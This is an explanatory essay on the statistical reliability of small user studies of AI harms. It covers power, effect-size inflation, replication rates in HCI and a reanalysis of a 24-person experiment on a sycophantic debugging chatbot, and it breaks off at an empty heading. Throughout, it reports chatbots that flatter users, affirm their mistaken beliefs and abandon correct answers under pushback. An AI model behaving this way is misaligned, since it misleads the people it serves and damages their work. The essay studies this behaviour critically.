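# How far to trust small user studies of harm from AI behaviour

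## What a user study measures and how small samples mislead

A user study is an experiment or observation in which people use a computer system, or read its output, while researchers measure their responses. The method is common in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, now use it to find out whether a model's behaviour harms the people who talk to it. Tests on the model alone can show that a chatbot flatters users, but researchers have to study people using the chatbot to learn whether the flattery harms them.

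Many of these studies are small. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reported from an experiment with 24 people that an overly agreeable chatbot made novices worse at debugging machine-learning models. A company deciding whether to retrain its own chatbot because of such a result needs to know how much a study of a few dozen people can show. Retraining costs money and may make the model worse in some other way, but doing nothing may leave a great many users exposed to a real harm.

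### The parts of a study

An experiment might randomly assign 25 participants to a flattering chatbot and 25 to a plainer one. Everybody solves a set of logic problems with their chatbot's help, and the researchers compare the two groups' average scores. The score is the outcome measure. The comparison condition is whatever the other group receives, in this case the plainer chatbot.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the chatbot, including ability, mood and experience with AI. But with 25 people per group, one group can easily end up with a few more good puzzle-solvers by luck, and most of the statistics in such a study are meant to account for this.

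The comparison condition determines which question a study answers. People who use a flattering chatbot may do worse than people who use a stern critic, yet no worse than people who use the ordinary product or no chatbot at all. A company deciding whether to change its ordinary product needs to know which comparison the researchers made.

In the imagined experiment each person uses one chatbot, which makes it a between-groups design. In a within-groups design each person uses both, usually in random order, and the researchers compare people with themselves. A strong puzzle-solver is then strong under both conditions, so the difference in talent between people cancels out of the comparison. By the standard formulas, if people's two scores correlate at 0.5, a within-groups study needs about a quarter as many people as a between-groups study to detect the same difference. Giner-Sorolla, Montoya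 and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Power to Detect What?* that judging studies only by their number of participants can underrate designs that use people efficiently. The drawbacks of a within-groups design are that people carry over what they learned in the first round, and that anyone who has seen both chatbots has a fair chance of guessing what the researchers expect.

### What counts as sycophancy

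Most of this work studies sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or good judgement support. Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. But the same experts agreed little when they rated how sycophantic 24 chatbot behaviours were. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, on a scale where 1 would mean that all the experts rated alike.

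The experts gave their highest rating to a chatbot that drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise also scored high. They rated a deferential tone close to neutral, although some of the literature treats it as a subtler form of the same vice.

This has already produced contradictory results about models. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark about validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two tests measuring different behaviours. The same caution applies to studies of harm. Bo and colleagues, for example, varied how readily the chatbot agreed with mistaken beliefs and deliberately left flattery out, so their result is evidence about agreement.

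A team at the University of Toronto has tried to put the measurement on a firmer footing for conversations that have no right answer, such as those about moral dilemmas or trouble in a relationship. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, began with 30 statements about a chatbot, which they drew from dictionary definitions and earlier research. Across three samples, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and said how far they agreed with statements from this pool. The researchers ended up with eight statements, which fall into three clusters:

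- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions;
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please;
- excitement about the conversation.

As a check, the researchers compared chatbots told to flatter and agree with chatbots told to challenge the user. The flattering chatbots scored higher by 2.3 standard deviations in one sample and about 1.6 in the next, both very large differences. Raters trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious it seemed to them, but more the more excited it seemed.

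This is a clear improvement on every team inventing its own questions, but the raters were onlookers, which limits what it can show about harm. Rehani and colleagues suspect that people notice sycophancy less when they are on the receiving end, since agreement with their own views tends to look like good sense. A high score also shows only that two chatbots behaved differently. The effect of that difference on anybody's beliefs or work has to be measured separately, and there is no reason to expect it to be anywhere near 2.3.

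### Significance, effect size and power

Back to the 50 puzzle-solvers. Suppose the flattered group scores lower. The chatbot may be responsible, or the luck of the assignment. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the chatbot in fact made no difference. By convention, researchers announce a statistically significant result when that probability falls below 5%. (It is a common mistake to read the p-value as the probability that the finding is false.)

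A p-value is also a poor guide to how large a difference is. Researchers measure that with an effect size, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the flattered group averages 2 points lower, d is 0.2. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's guidelines, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) surveys the statistics in papers at CHI, the largest human-computer interaction conference. It describes these guidelines as the most frequently used and notes the standing complaint that they ignore context.

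The complaint is a good one. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 5% of people would fall below some danger line without the flattering chatbot. If the chatbot lowers scores by d = 0.2, that share rises to about 7.4%. For a product with millions of users, this "small" effect could be serious.

Any estimate is uncertain, so careful researchers report it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in 95% of samples.

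Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues trace this figure to Cohen's intuition, which he offered "diffidently", that a false alarm is four times as bad for science as a miss. A 5% risk of a false alarm is therefore paired with a 20% risk of a miss, which is 80% power.

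For two equal groups, 80% power and the 5% threshold, the number of people required in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

The formula follows from the standard error of the estimated d (its typical distance from the truth), which is about √(2/n) with n people per group. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² / d², or 15.7 / d².

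Detecting a medium effect of d = 0.5 therefore takes about 63 people per group. An effect of 0.2 takes 392 per group, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,570. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues give a total of 787 people for d = 0.2, three more than this shortcut gives. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so studies of subtle harms quickly become expensive.

Researchers in HCI rarely do this calculation beforehand. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used a power analysis. When the budget fixes the sample size, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend doing the calculation in reverse to find the effect size the study has a good chance of detecting. With 25 people per group, d = √(15.7/25), or about 0.8. That is a large effect, and a study of that size may miss a smaller one.

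### A worked example with 25 people per group

Suppose the flattering chatbot really does lower scores, by d = 0.2. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) sets out a way to calculate, for an assumed true effect, what would happen if the same study were run many times. The method gives how often the result would be significant, how often a significant result would point the wrong way, and by how much significant results would overstate the true effect. The numbers that follow come from applying the paper's formulas to this case and do not appear in the paper itself.

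The standard error is √(2/25), or 0.283, so the true effect of 0.2 is only 0.71 standard errors from zero. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. That is a d of 0.55, or 0.57 under the t test that a researcher would actually run on samples this small. Even before anyone collects data, it is therefore clear that any significant estimate will be at least 0.57, nearly three times the true effect.

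Now picture 1,000 laboratories that each run the study once. An estimate lands beyond the bar in the right direction 10.5% of the time and in the wrong direction 0.4% of the time, which makes the power 10.9%. About 890 laboratories find nothing significant. About 105 find that flattery hurts performance, and 4 find that it helps, so roughly 3.5% of the significant results have the wrong sign. The significant estimates average 0.69 in size, 3.4 times the truth. (The exact t test makes it slightly worse: power of 10.7%, an average of 0.71, an overstatement of 3.6 times and a wrong sign in 3.7% of cases.)

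The same calculation for other true effects, still with 25 people per group, gives this:

| True d | Power | Average significant estimate | Overstatement | Wrong sign among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.67 | 6.7 times | 16% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.69 | 3.4 times | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.76 | 1.5 times | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 0.90 | 1.1 times | practically none |

The third column shows that a significant result averages about 0.7 whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.5. A significant estimate from a study this small therefore depends much more on the sample size than on the true effect.

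Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink (2020)* proves that the relative inflation grows as power falls, and that once power drops below 50%, confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than their nominal rate. In the example with a true d of 0.2, only about 73% of the nominal 95% intervals around significant results include 0.2.

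Power of 11% is close to ordinary. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage (2020)*, a study of randomised controlled trials, works with a median power of 13%, at which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect being studied, and even nearly 3,000 people can be too few. Gelman and Carlin reanalysed a finding from 2,972 survey respondents that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on the sex ratio at birth suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

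The weak point of this method is its first step, which is to assume a size for the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that this figure come from outside the study, for instance from a review of earlier research, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For a newly noticed harm there may be no earlier research, and a sceptic can make any finding look worthless by assuming a small enough effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the main critique of the method, argues that its measures do not help researchers to design studies properly or interpret results. It favours reporting either an estimate adjusted for bias or the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect that could have reached significance. The factor of 3.4 is an average over many hypothetical studies, so dividing one real study's estimate by 3.4 does not correct it.

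The critical effect size has the advantage of not requiring a guess about the true effect, but for a company with only one paper, it leads to much the same conclusion. An estimate of 0.6 or 0.7 from 25 people per group is just above the lowest value that could have been statistically significant. It may be evidence that some harm exists, but it deserves very little trust as a measure of how much.

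### Selective publication, flexible analysis and preregistration

If all 1,000 laboratories published, a reader could average their estimates and get 0.2 back. The inflation appears because the other 890 results go unpublished, and a good deal of evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before the researchers collect data. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because teams choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, but the gap is still very large, and a 96% success rate is hard to reach honestly with the low statistical power common in psychology.

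Researchers can also filter results within a single study, because they choose which outcomes to analyse, which participants to exclude and when to stop recruiting. Making those choices after looking at the data, often with the 5% significance threshold in mind, is called p-hacking. Finding a pattern first and then writing as though it had been predicted is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Neither requires bad faith. A chatbot study that collects ratings of trust, enjoyment, usefulness and confidence gives researchers several outcomes to choose from. If a study tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% threshold and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. Picking the most striking outcome also tends to overstate the effect, because chance often helps make that outcome stand out.

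The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers post a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Readers can then check whether the headline outcome is the one the researchers set out to test. In principle this blocks HARKing and most p-hacking.

The evidence on how well preregistration works in practice is mixed. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports that the median effect was a correlation of 0.16 in preregistered psychology studies and 0.36 in studies without preregistration. The comparison did not match studies by topic, so reduced inflation may not explain the whole gap. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) did match studies, pairing 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones from the same years and leaving out Registered Reports. The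 preregistered studies had larger samples and more often contained a power analysis, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

Preregistration probably does little to reduce p-hacking when the plan is vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and concluded that preregistrations often lack a plan of analysis, or lack enough detail to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, they reported no meaningful difference between preregistered trials and the rest, but significantly less p-hacking where the researchers had filed a complete plan. A preregistration is therefore worth reading to see what it commits the researchers to.

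Even a perfect plan does not solve the statistical problems of a small sample. A preregistered study with 25 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 still has 11% power, and if its result is significant, the estimate will be about three and a half times too large on average. Preregistration also does not oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result, although it leaves a public record that the study took place.

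### When a small study finds no harm

About 890 of the 1,000 laboratories found no significant difference between the chatbots, even though flattery did lower scores in every one of them. Any one of those results would give a company almost no evidence that its product is safe, because a study of this size finds no significant difference almost as often when flattery does harm of d = 0.2 (89% of the time) as when it is harmless (95%).

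The confidence interval shows this more clearly than the p-value. If such a study estimates the harm at 0.1, its 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.65. The data are then compatible with both a moderate benefit and a harm larger than Cohen's "medium", so describing the result as "no significant effect" is misleading.

Researchers who want to show that a harm is negligible have to test for that directly. *Beyond "non-significant" results (2026)* recommends equivalence testing with two one-sided tests. The researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice, say 0.2 in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out a harm that large, and the other whether they rule out a benefit that large. If both succeed, the researchers can claim practical equivalence; otherwise the study is inconclusive. By the standard formula, ruling out effects of 0.2 with 80% power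 takes about 430 people per group when the true effect is zero, compared with 392 to detect an effect of that size.

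## How experiments on people and computers have fared on repetition

An experiment with 25 people per group, like the imagined test of a flattering chatbot, is about the normal size in HCI. Several researchers have counted the participants in the field's papers, and fewer have checked whether published results hold up when somebody repeats a study.

Repeating the work can mean two things. In a replication, researchers collect new data to test an earlier claim. In a reproduction, they rerun the original analysis on the original data. A result that came from a lucky sample should reproduce perfectly, since the same numbers go into the same formulas, but it may well fail to replicate. (Usage varies. The ACM, the computing society that runs CHI, awards a "reproducibility" badge when a different team repeats a study with the same experimental setup, as *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026) explains.)

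### How many people take part

Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all 465 papers and shorter notes that CHI published in 2014. These contained 606 user studies, 560 of which reported a sample size. The most common sample size was 12 people, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. The mean was 4,119 because a few studies used very large datasets.

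These figures cover very different kinds of work. Caine classed 44% of the studies as qualitative, meaning that they contained no statistical analysis. Twelve long interviews can teach a researcher a great deal without a power calculation, so the averages for experiments are more relevant here. After Caine removed extreme cases, in-person experiments averaged 17 participants in within-groups designs and 26 in between-groups designs. Online between-groups experiments averaged 236.

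If 26 people are split evenly into two groups, the smallest effect the study can detect with 80% power is about d = 1.1 by the formula given earlier, well above Cohen's "large". Its power to detect an effect of 0.8 is about 50%.

Caine gives a similar figure for within-groups experiments, a power of 0.49 to find a large effect with 17 people and two conditions. That looks too low. The standard formula gives 0.49 for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores, and about 0.87 for a large effect of 0.8. In-person within-groups experiments at CHI therefore had more power than Caine suggests, although they would still miss most subtle harms.

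Caine also warns reviewers against rejecting a paper just because its sample feels "too small". A study doesn't become valid at a particular sample size. Each additional participant adds some information, with diminishing returns, so a study of 20 people is weak evidence but should still count for a little.

The more recent audit, by Ortloff and colleagues, covers 2019 to 2023, when CHI published 3,724 papers. Of these, 1,692 reported statistical tests, and the researchers could extract usable effect sizes from 599. Among those 599, the median sample was 50 people for between-groups designs and 28.5 for within-groups designs. A two-group experiment of median size therefore has 25 people per group, like the imagined one, and the same 11% power to detect an effect of 0.2. Sample sizes varied a lot by topic. The between-groups median was 244 in security and privacy but 32 in virtual reality,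 where the equipment limits how many people can take part.

Studies with smaller samples tended to report larger effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for between-groups designs and −0.24 for within-groups designs. The selective publication described earlier would produce this pattern. Sensible planning could too, since researchers who expect a large effect need fewer people. But such planning would normally include a power analysis, and only 5 of 519 experimental papers in the earlier count had one. Inflated effect sizes probably explain a good part of the correlation. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since papers near the median sample size reported effects of every magnitude, from very small to very large. The correlation was also weaker than in psychology, where an analysis of 447 papers found −0.48.

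The audit has weaknesses too. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracted the statistics, and the researchers compared its output with 25 papers that one of them had coded by hand. In those papers, the model missed 42 of the 130 relevant effect sizes, more than half of them because the numbers appeared only in tables. It got the sign wrong twice but never reported a wrong value. It also got the sample size wrong for 12 of the 64 tests it found. In the full collection it did report wrong values. Automatic checks flagged 235 suspicious effect sizes there, and the researchers threw out 34 as wrong.

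A more serious limitation is that nearly two-thirds of the quantitative papers gave no usable effect size. Some authors report effect sizes only for their significant results, as Ortloff and colleagues point out, and this alone could create part of the correlation.

The audit also gives a typical effect size for planning new studies. The middle of the range for between-groups designs was d = 0.44, and a researcher planning for that effect needs 81 people per group. If published effects are twice the true ones, a study of that size has only about 29% power. Ortloff and colleagues expect that publication bias has inflated their figures and recommend them only as a starting point.

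### Power in security studies

Researchers have examined statistical power more closely in studies of how people use security software than in most of HCI. In *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) took 431 statistical tests from a sample of 146 studies published between 2006 and 2016. To calculate power, Groß worked out how likely each sample was to detect a small, a medium and a large effect by Cohen's guidelines, rather than using the studies' own estimates of effect size, which may be inflated.

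A considerable number of the tests were underpowered, and the worst cases were small studies that ran many tests. Groß then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of related tests so that running more tests doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm. Significant results from underpowered studies often lost their significance after the correction, while those from adequately powered studies kept it. Groß also found that reported effects were larger where power was lower. However, the studies covered very different topics, and Groß cautions that such variety can distort the usual graphical check for publication bias.

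Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier review of security research on software developers, in which 20 quantitative studies gave enough information for a power calculation. None had adequate power to detect a small effect, and 11 lacked the power to detect even a large one.

### Replications in HCI

Low power matters more because other teams seldom repeat important studies with more people. For *Is Once Enough?* (2014), Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues read 891 papers published between 2008 and 2010 at CHI and in three journals. They found 28 papers that reported trying to replicate an earlier result, which is 3% of the total, or 6.5% of the 429 that reported a suitable experiment.

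In the original paper, 14 of those 28 replications agreed with the earlier result, including one that again failed to find an effect. Seven had mixed results, 3 failed, and the coders could not classify the other 4. Of the 24 they could classify, 58% succeeded and only about one in eight failed outright. Later accounts of these results can mislead. *The State of Replication at IEEE ISMAR and IEEE VR* (Arefin, Biener and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 50% succeeded, and a reader could easily conclude that the other half failed.

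This result is less encouraging than it sounds. Only 3 of the 28 were strict replications, which follow the original as closely as possible, and 17 changed the method substantially. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) describes many of the replications as accidental. When Hornbæk and colleagues asked the researchers behind the replications, 13 of the 23 who replied said they had not planned their study as one. They were typically testing a new interface and compared it with an older one along the way. Nobody chose the 28 claims as a fair sample of the field, so the 58% cannot serve as its replication rate.

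The bar for agreement was also low. Twenty-two of the papers compared their results with the original in general terms such as "consistent with", and only two compared effect sizes. In one example from Hornbæk and colleagues, a team repeated a study of how people perceive charts, found a significant effect where the original had found one, and called the results consistent. Hornbæk and colleagues roughly estimate the new effect at d = 0.13, against 1.58 or 0.79 in the original. A drop of that size would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to act on the effect.

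Arefin and colleagues examined 2,167 papers from the two leading conferences on virtual and augmented reality, published from 2010 to 2024, and found 83 replications. That is 6.3% of the papers with a suitable user study, almost the same share as in HCI a decade earlier.

Arefin and colleagues surveyed 61 academics, who rated the importance of replication at 5.54 out of 7 on average but named money, time and the difficulty of publishing as obstacles. In its 2014 instructions to authors, CHI called originality "not just helpful but essential", which probably discouraged replication.

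### Reproducing the original analysis

Reproducing a result from the original data ought to be far easier than replicating the study, since it requires no new participants. Iarygina and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction*, tried to reproduce the published results of every CHI paper that had shared both its study data and its analysis code. They fully succeeded for 49% of the papers.

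A failure here means that an outsider could not fully confirm the published numbers, even with the study's own materials. It does not show that the finding is false, since a missing file or a change in a software package can stop an analysis from running.

The 49% also comes from an unusual group of papers. Ballou and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 3% of CHI papers from 2016 and 2017 shared their data, and *Revibing Code from Papers* cites studies that put the share of CHI authors who release their code at 2% to 3.5%. Iarygina and colleagues report that sharing has become more common, but they could test only papers whose authors had volunteered to be checked. Such authors probably keep tidier files than their colleagues, in which case the rate for CHI as a whole would be lower than 49%, though nobody can measure it unless the other authors share their materials.

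Researchers have ordinary reasons for not sharing. The 18 early-career HCI researchers interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* (2024) mentioned weak incentives, lack of time, limited training and worries about participants' privacy. *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, a survey of people who had published at CHI in 2018 and 2019, attributes part of the problem to misunderstandings about what sharing is for.

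Jason Collins is less forgiving in the essay *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. Collins argues that sharing data and materials should take minimal effort, since the data mostly come from abstract laboratory tasks and are hardly sensitive. Collins therefore treats materials that are in no state to share as a warning sign. That seems fair for a puzzle-solving study, but less so when people tell a chatbot about their marriage. Even then, a company could ask for the analysis code and the exact instructions given to the chatbot, neither of which exposes anyone.

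### A large test of social and behavioural science

HCI has no replication project that picked claims systematically and tested them with large samples. The nearest equivalent is in neighbouring fields, where Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, *Nature*, 2026). The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

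About half the claims replicated, meaning the repeat study gave a significant result that matched the original pattern. The rate was 49.3% counting each paper once and 55.1% counting each claim once. For about 10% of the papers, the repeat gave a significant result that went against the original.

These percentages depend on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest figure counts a replication as successful if the original estimate fell within the replication's confidence interval. The highest counts it as successful if the old and new data are significant when pooled, which uses the original result as evidence for its own replication.

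The change in effect size is more informative. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In an experiment with two equal groups, those correlations correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.52 and 0.20. Detecting the smaller effect with the same statistical power takes more than six times as many participants.

Some decline was bound to happen because the project tested only positive results. These tend to be inflated partly by chance, and a new sample is unlikely to repeat the same chance effects, a pattern called regression to the mean. To check how much this restriction had excluded, Tyner and colleagues collected every outcome, significant or not, from a subset of 200 papers. Almost 90% were significant, so the restriction left out only about a tenth of published outcomes and probably explains only a modest part of the drop. Most of the selection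 for positive results would have happened before publication.

Replications can also miss a real effect. The typical one in this project had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original estimate. But with 545 people, the median replication sample, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Many of the "failed" replications are therefore compatible with a real effect much smaller than first reported.

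The 49% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a given study of chatbots will replicate, because the project included no computing conferences and all of its papers are older than today's chatbots. The original studies were also larger than those in HCI, with a median of 206 people where effect sizes could be compared, against 50 at CHI for between-groups designs. Other things being equal, smaller studies should replicate less well.

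Other differences could push the rate up. Researchers who build their own chatbot can make the conditions as different as they like, and a stark contrast tends to produce an effect that even a small study can reliably find. For example, it would be surprising if another team found no difference between the effects of the flattering and challenging chatbots in Rehani and colleagues' work.

An average also hides how much claims differ. Arefin and colleagues recount that in an earlier project that replicated 100 psychology studies, success depended mainly on the strength of the original evidence, such as the p-value, and much less on the replicating team's expertise. A result with a p-value of 0.04 from 40 people should be given lower odds of replicating than one with a p-value of 0.0001 from 400. The *Nature* project still gives a reason to start from a smaller effect than the published one,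 since the replication estimate was smaller in 80% of the papers where the researchers could compare the two.

### Rounded buttons

One replication of a website design study shows how drastically a reported effect can shrink. In 2023, marketing researchers Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that people click more on web elements with rounded corners than on square ones. Their main evidence was a randomised test on a company's website, in which rounding the corners raised the click rate by 55%.

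Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) did not believe this result. Several of them had run online experiments at large companies, where changing a page typically shifts behaviour by less than 1%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, they compared square and rounded buttons on three much busier websites, those of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, Obs and Obs-BYGG.

| Experiment | Sample | Click rate, square | Click rate, rounded | Relative increase |
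|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2,896,107 users | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% |
| Obs-BYGG | 2,250,232 users | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% |
| Obs | 1,954,152 users | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% |

None of the three new results was significant. Combined, they show a 0.21% increase in clicks, with a p-value of 0.08. If rounded corners have any effect, it is hundreds of times smaller than the original estimate.

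The original percentages correspond to 32 clicks on the square version and 53 on the rounded one. With so few clicks, only an increase of about 52% or more could reach significance. The observed increase of 55% was just above that threshold, with a p-value of 0.037. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true increase were 2%, the test would have had 3% power, and a significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by a factor of about 28. Detecting a 2% increase reliably would have required about 516,000 users for each version.

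The new experiments are not exact copies. Nobody can repeat the test on the original website, which no longer exists. The first study counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button, while SeaWorld counted clicks on any button, which might dilute an effect confined to a few of them. Dilution cannot explain the Norwegian results, however, because those sites changed a single add-to-cart button and measured clicks on that same button. Their 95% confidence intervals, by the standard formula, rule out any increase above about 1.6%. Rounded corners may matter on a small company's contact page and almost nowhere else, but the first study's claim was much more general.

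Kohavi and colleagues also asked people with experience of online experiments to predict the result before any new data were available. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten such tests, the median prediction was a 0.1% increase and the highest was 8.2%. The respondents had volunteered through a LinkedIn poll, and the researchers do not count their guesses as evidence about the buttons. Even so, the poll suggests that a company could easily check a surprising paper by asking people who have run similar experiments how large an effect they would expect.

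The 55% result is a poor guide to how much other small studies exaggerate. Kohavi and colleagues picked it because it looked implausible, and rounding a button's corners is about as slight a change as a designer can make. An hour's conversation with a chatbot that agrees with everything has far more opportunity to affect somebody. The sample of 919 was far too small to measure the effect of rounded corners, but it could be ample for a change that really did alter behaviour by half.

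### Nudges in journals and in government

Comparing whole groups of trials, as can be done with nudges, avoids the problem of picking one notorious case. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter or a well-timed reminder, that leaves people free to choose as before. Academics have published many trials of nudges, and governments have set up "nudge units" that test them on the public, often with very large samples.

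DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of 126 trials that two of these units had run in the United States, covering more than 23 million people. The records included unpublished trials, so disappointing results were not left out. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third, compared with 1.4 points, or about 8%, in the nudge units' trials.

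Some of this gap could arise because academics tested bolder nudges or worked on problems where people's behaviour is easier to change. DellaVigna and Linos built a statistical model to separate the possible causes and concluded that selective publication in the journals, made worse by low power, accounts for about 70% of the difference. Differences in the nudges account for most of the rest.

Unlike the rounded buttons, the nudges still worked at scale. The average effect of 1.4 points across millions of people was clearly distinguishable from zero, and may be well worth having from a reminder that costs almost nothing. Someone who had read only the journals would have been right that nudges change behaviour, but would have expected an effect about six times too large. That error does little damage when the remedy is a cheap change to a letter. It matters much more when the remedy is expensive,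 because a programme that pays for itself at 8.7 points can easily lose money at 1.4.

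## Four small experiments on AI assistance, with 24 to 58 participants

Researchers and journalists have drawn strong conclusions about AI assistance from experiments with a few dozen participants. Of the four experiments covered here, one tested a sycophantic debugging assistant, two tested the security of AI-assisted code, and one tested essay writing with ChatGPT. The papers give few confidence intervals, so most of those below were calculated from the published figures, as were most estimates of the smallest effect each study had 80% power to detect.

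### A sycophantic debugging assistant

Bo and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student worked on two short programs that trained models, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict wine quality. The researchers planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program to improve the model, with help from a sycophantic chatbot on one program and a less sycophantic chatbot on the other. The researchers balanced the order and which chatbot went with which program.

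Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before either chatbot answered a question, a separate AI model with access to the solutions gave it a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them. They gave the other chatbot no such instruction, and it tended to correct the listed misconceptions.

The main performance measure was the share of the possible improvement in the model's F1 score that each student achieved. F1 falls with both false alarms and misses. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003), a gap of 44.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 72. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the differences between each student's two scores gives an effect size of 0.69, with an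 interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.1.

Bo and colleagues chose 24 people because that gives 80% power to detect a standardised difference of 0.6, or about 39 points in this experiment. A true gap of 15 points would matter to most students, but a study of this size would have only about a one in five chance of producing a significant result. The observed gap is well above the 27 points needed for significance, so it is decent evidence that the two chatbots had different effects, though it is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

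The comparison is a bigger problem than the sample. Every student used one of the two experimental chatbots, so the experiment cannot show whether sycophancy left anyone worse off than they would have been with an ordinary chatbot or none at all. For students with the sycophantic chatbot, the average change from the unimproved program was close to zero, with an interval from about −22% to 31%. The list of misconceptions also made the less sycophantic chatbot more corrective than a normal product. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they measured between the two chatbots may be "artificially amplified".

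They also asked students to begin with their own theories about what was wrong. In pilot sessions, some students had instead asked the chatbot to find the problem, and the two chatbots then behaved much alike. The harm may therefore be limited to people who start with a mistaken theory. Many people do, but the average harm across all users would be smaller than in this experiment.

The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on performance. Before and after each task, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, on a scale from −100 to 100. A regression estimated that sycophancy lowered their accuracy by 21.6 points, with an interval for the effect from about −35 to −8. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but the published coefficient and standard error imply about 0.001. The same regression includes an adjustment of +17.2 for students who already used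 chatbots a lot. Under the usual coding, the 21.6-point loss applies only to light users, and the estimate for heavy users is a loss of about 4 points. The number of statements that students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

Later summaries omit these qualifications. Ye and colleagues, whose team includes Bo, cite the experiment in their introduction for the claim that sycophantic interactions "impair task performance and learning". They do not mention that it had 24 participants or that it compared the sycophantic chatbot with an unusually corrective one. The word "learning" also overstates the evidence, which was confidence ratings collected minutes after the task. An introduction that lists half a dozen findings rarely has room for sample sizes, but anyone who reads only that sentence will think the matter is settled.

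### Two experiments on insecure code

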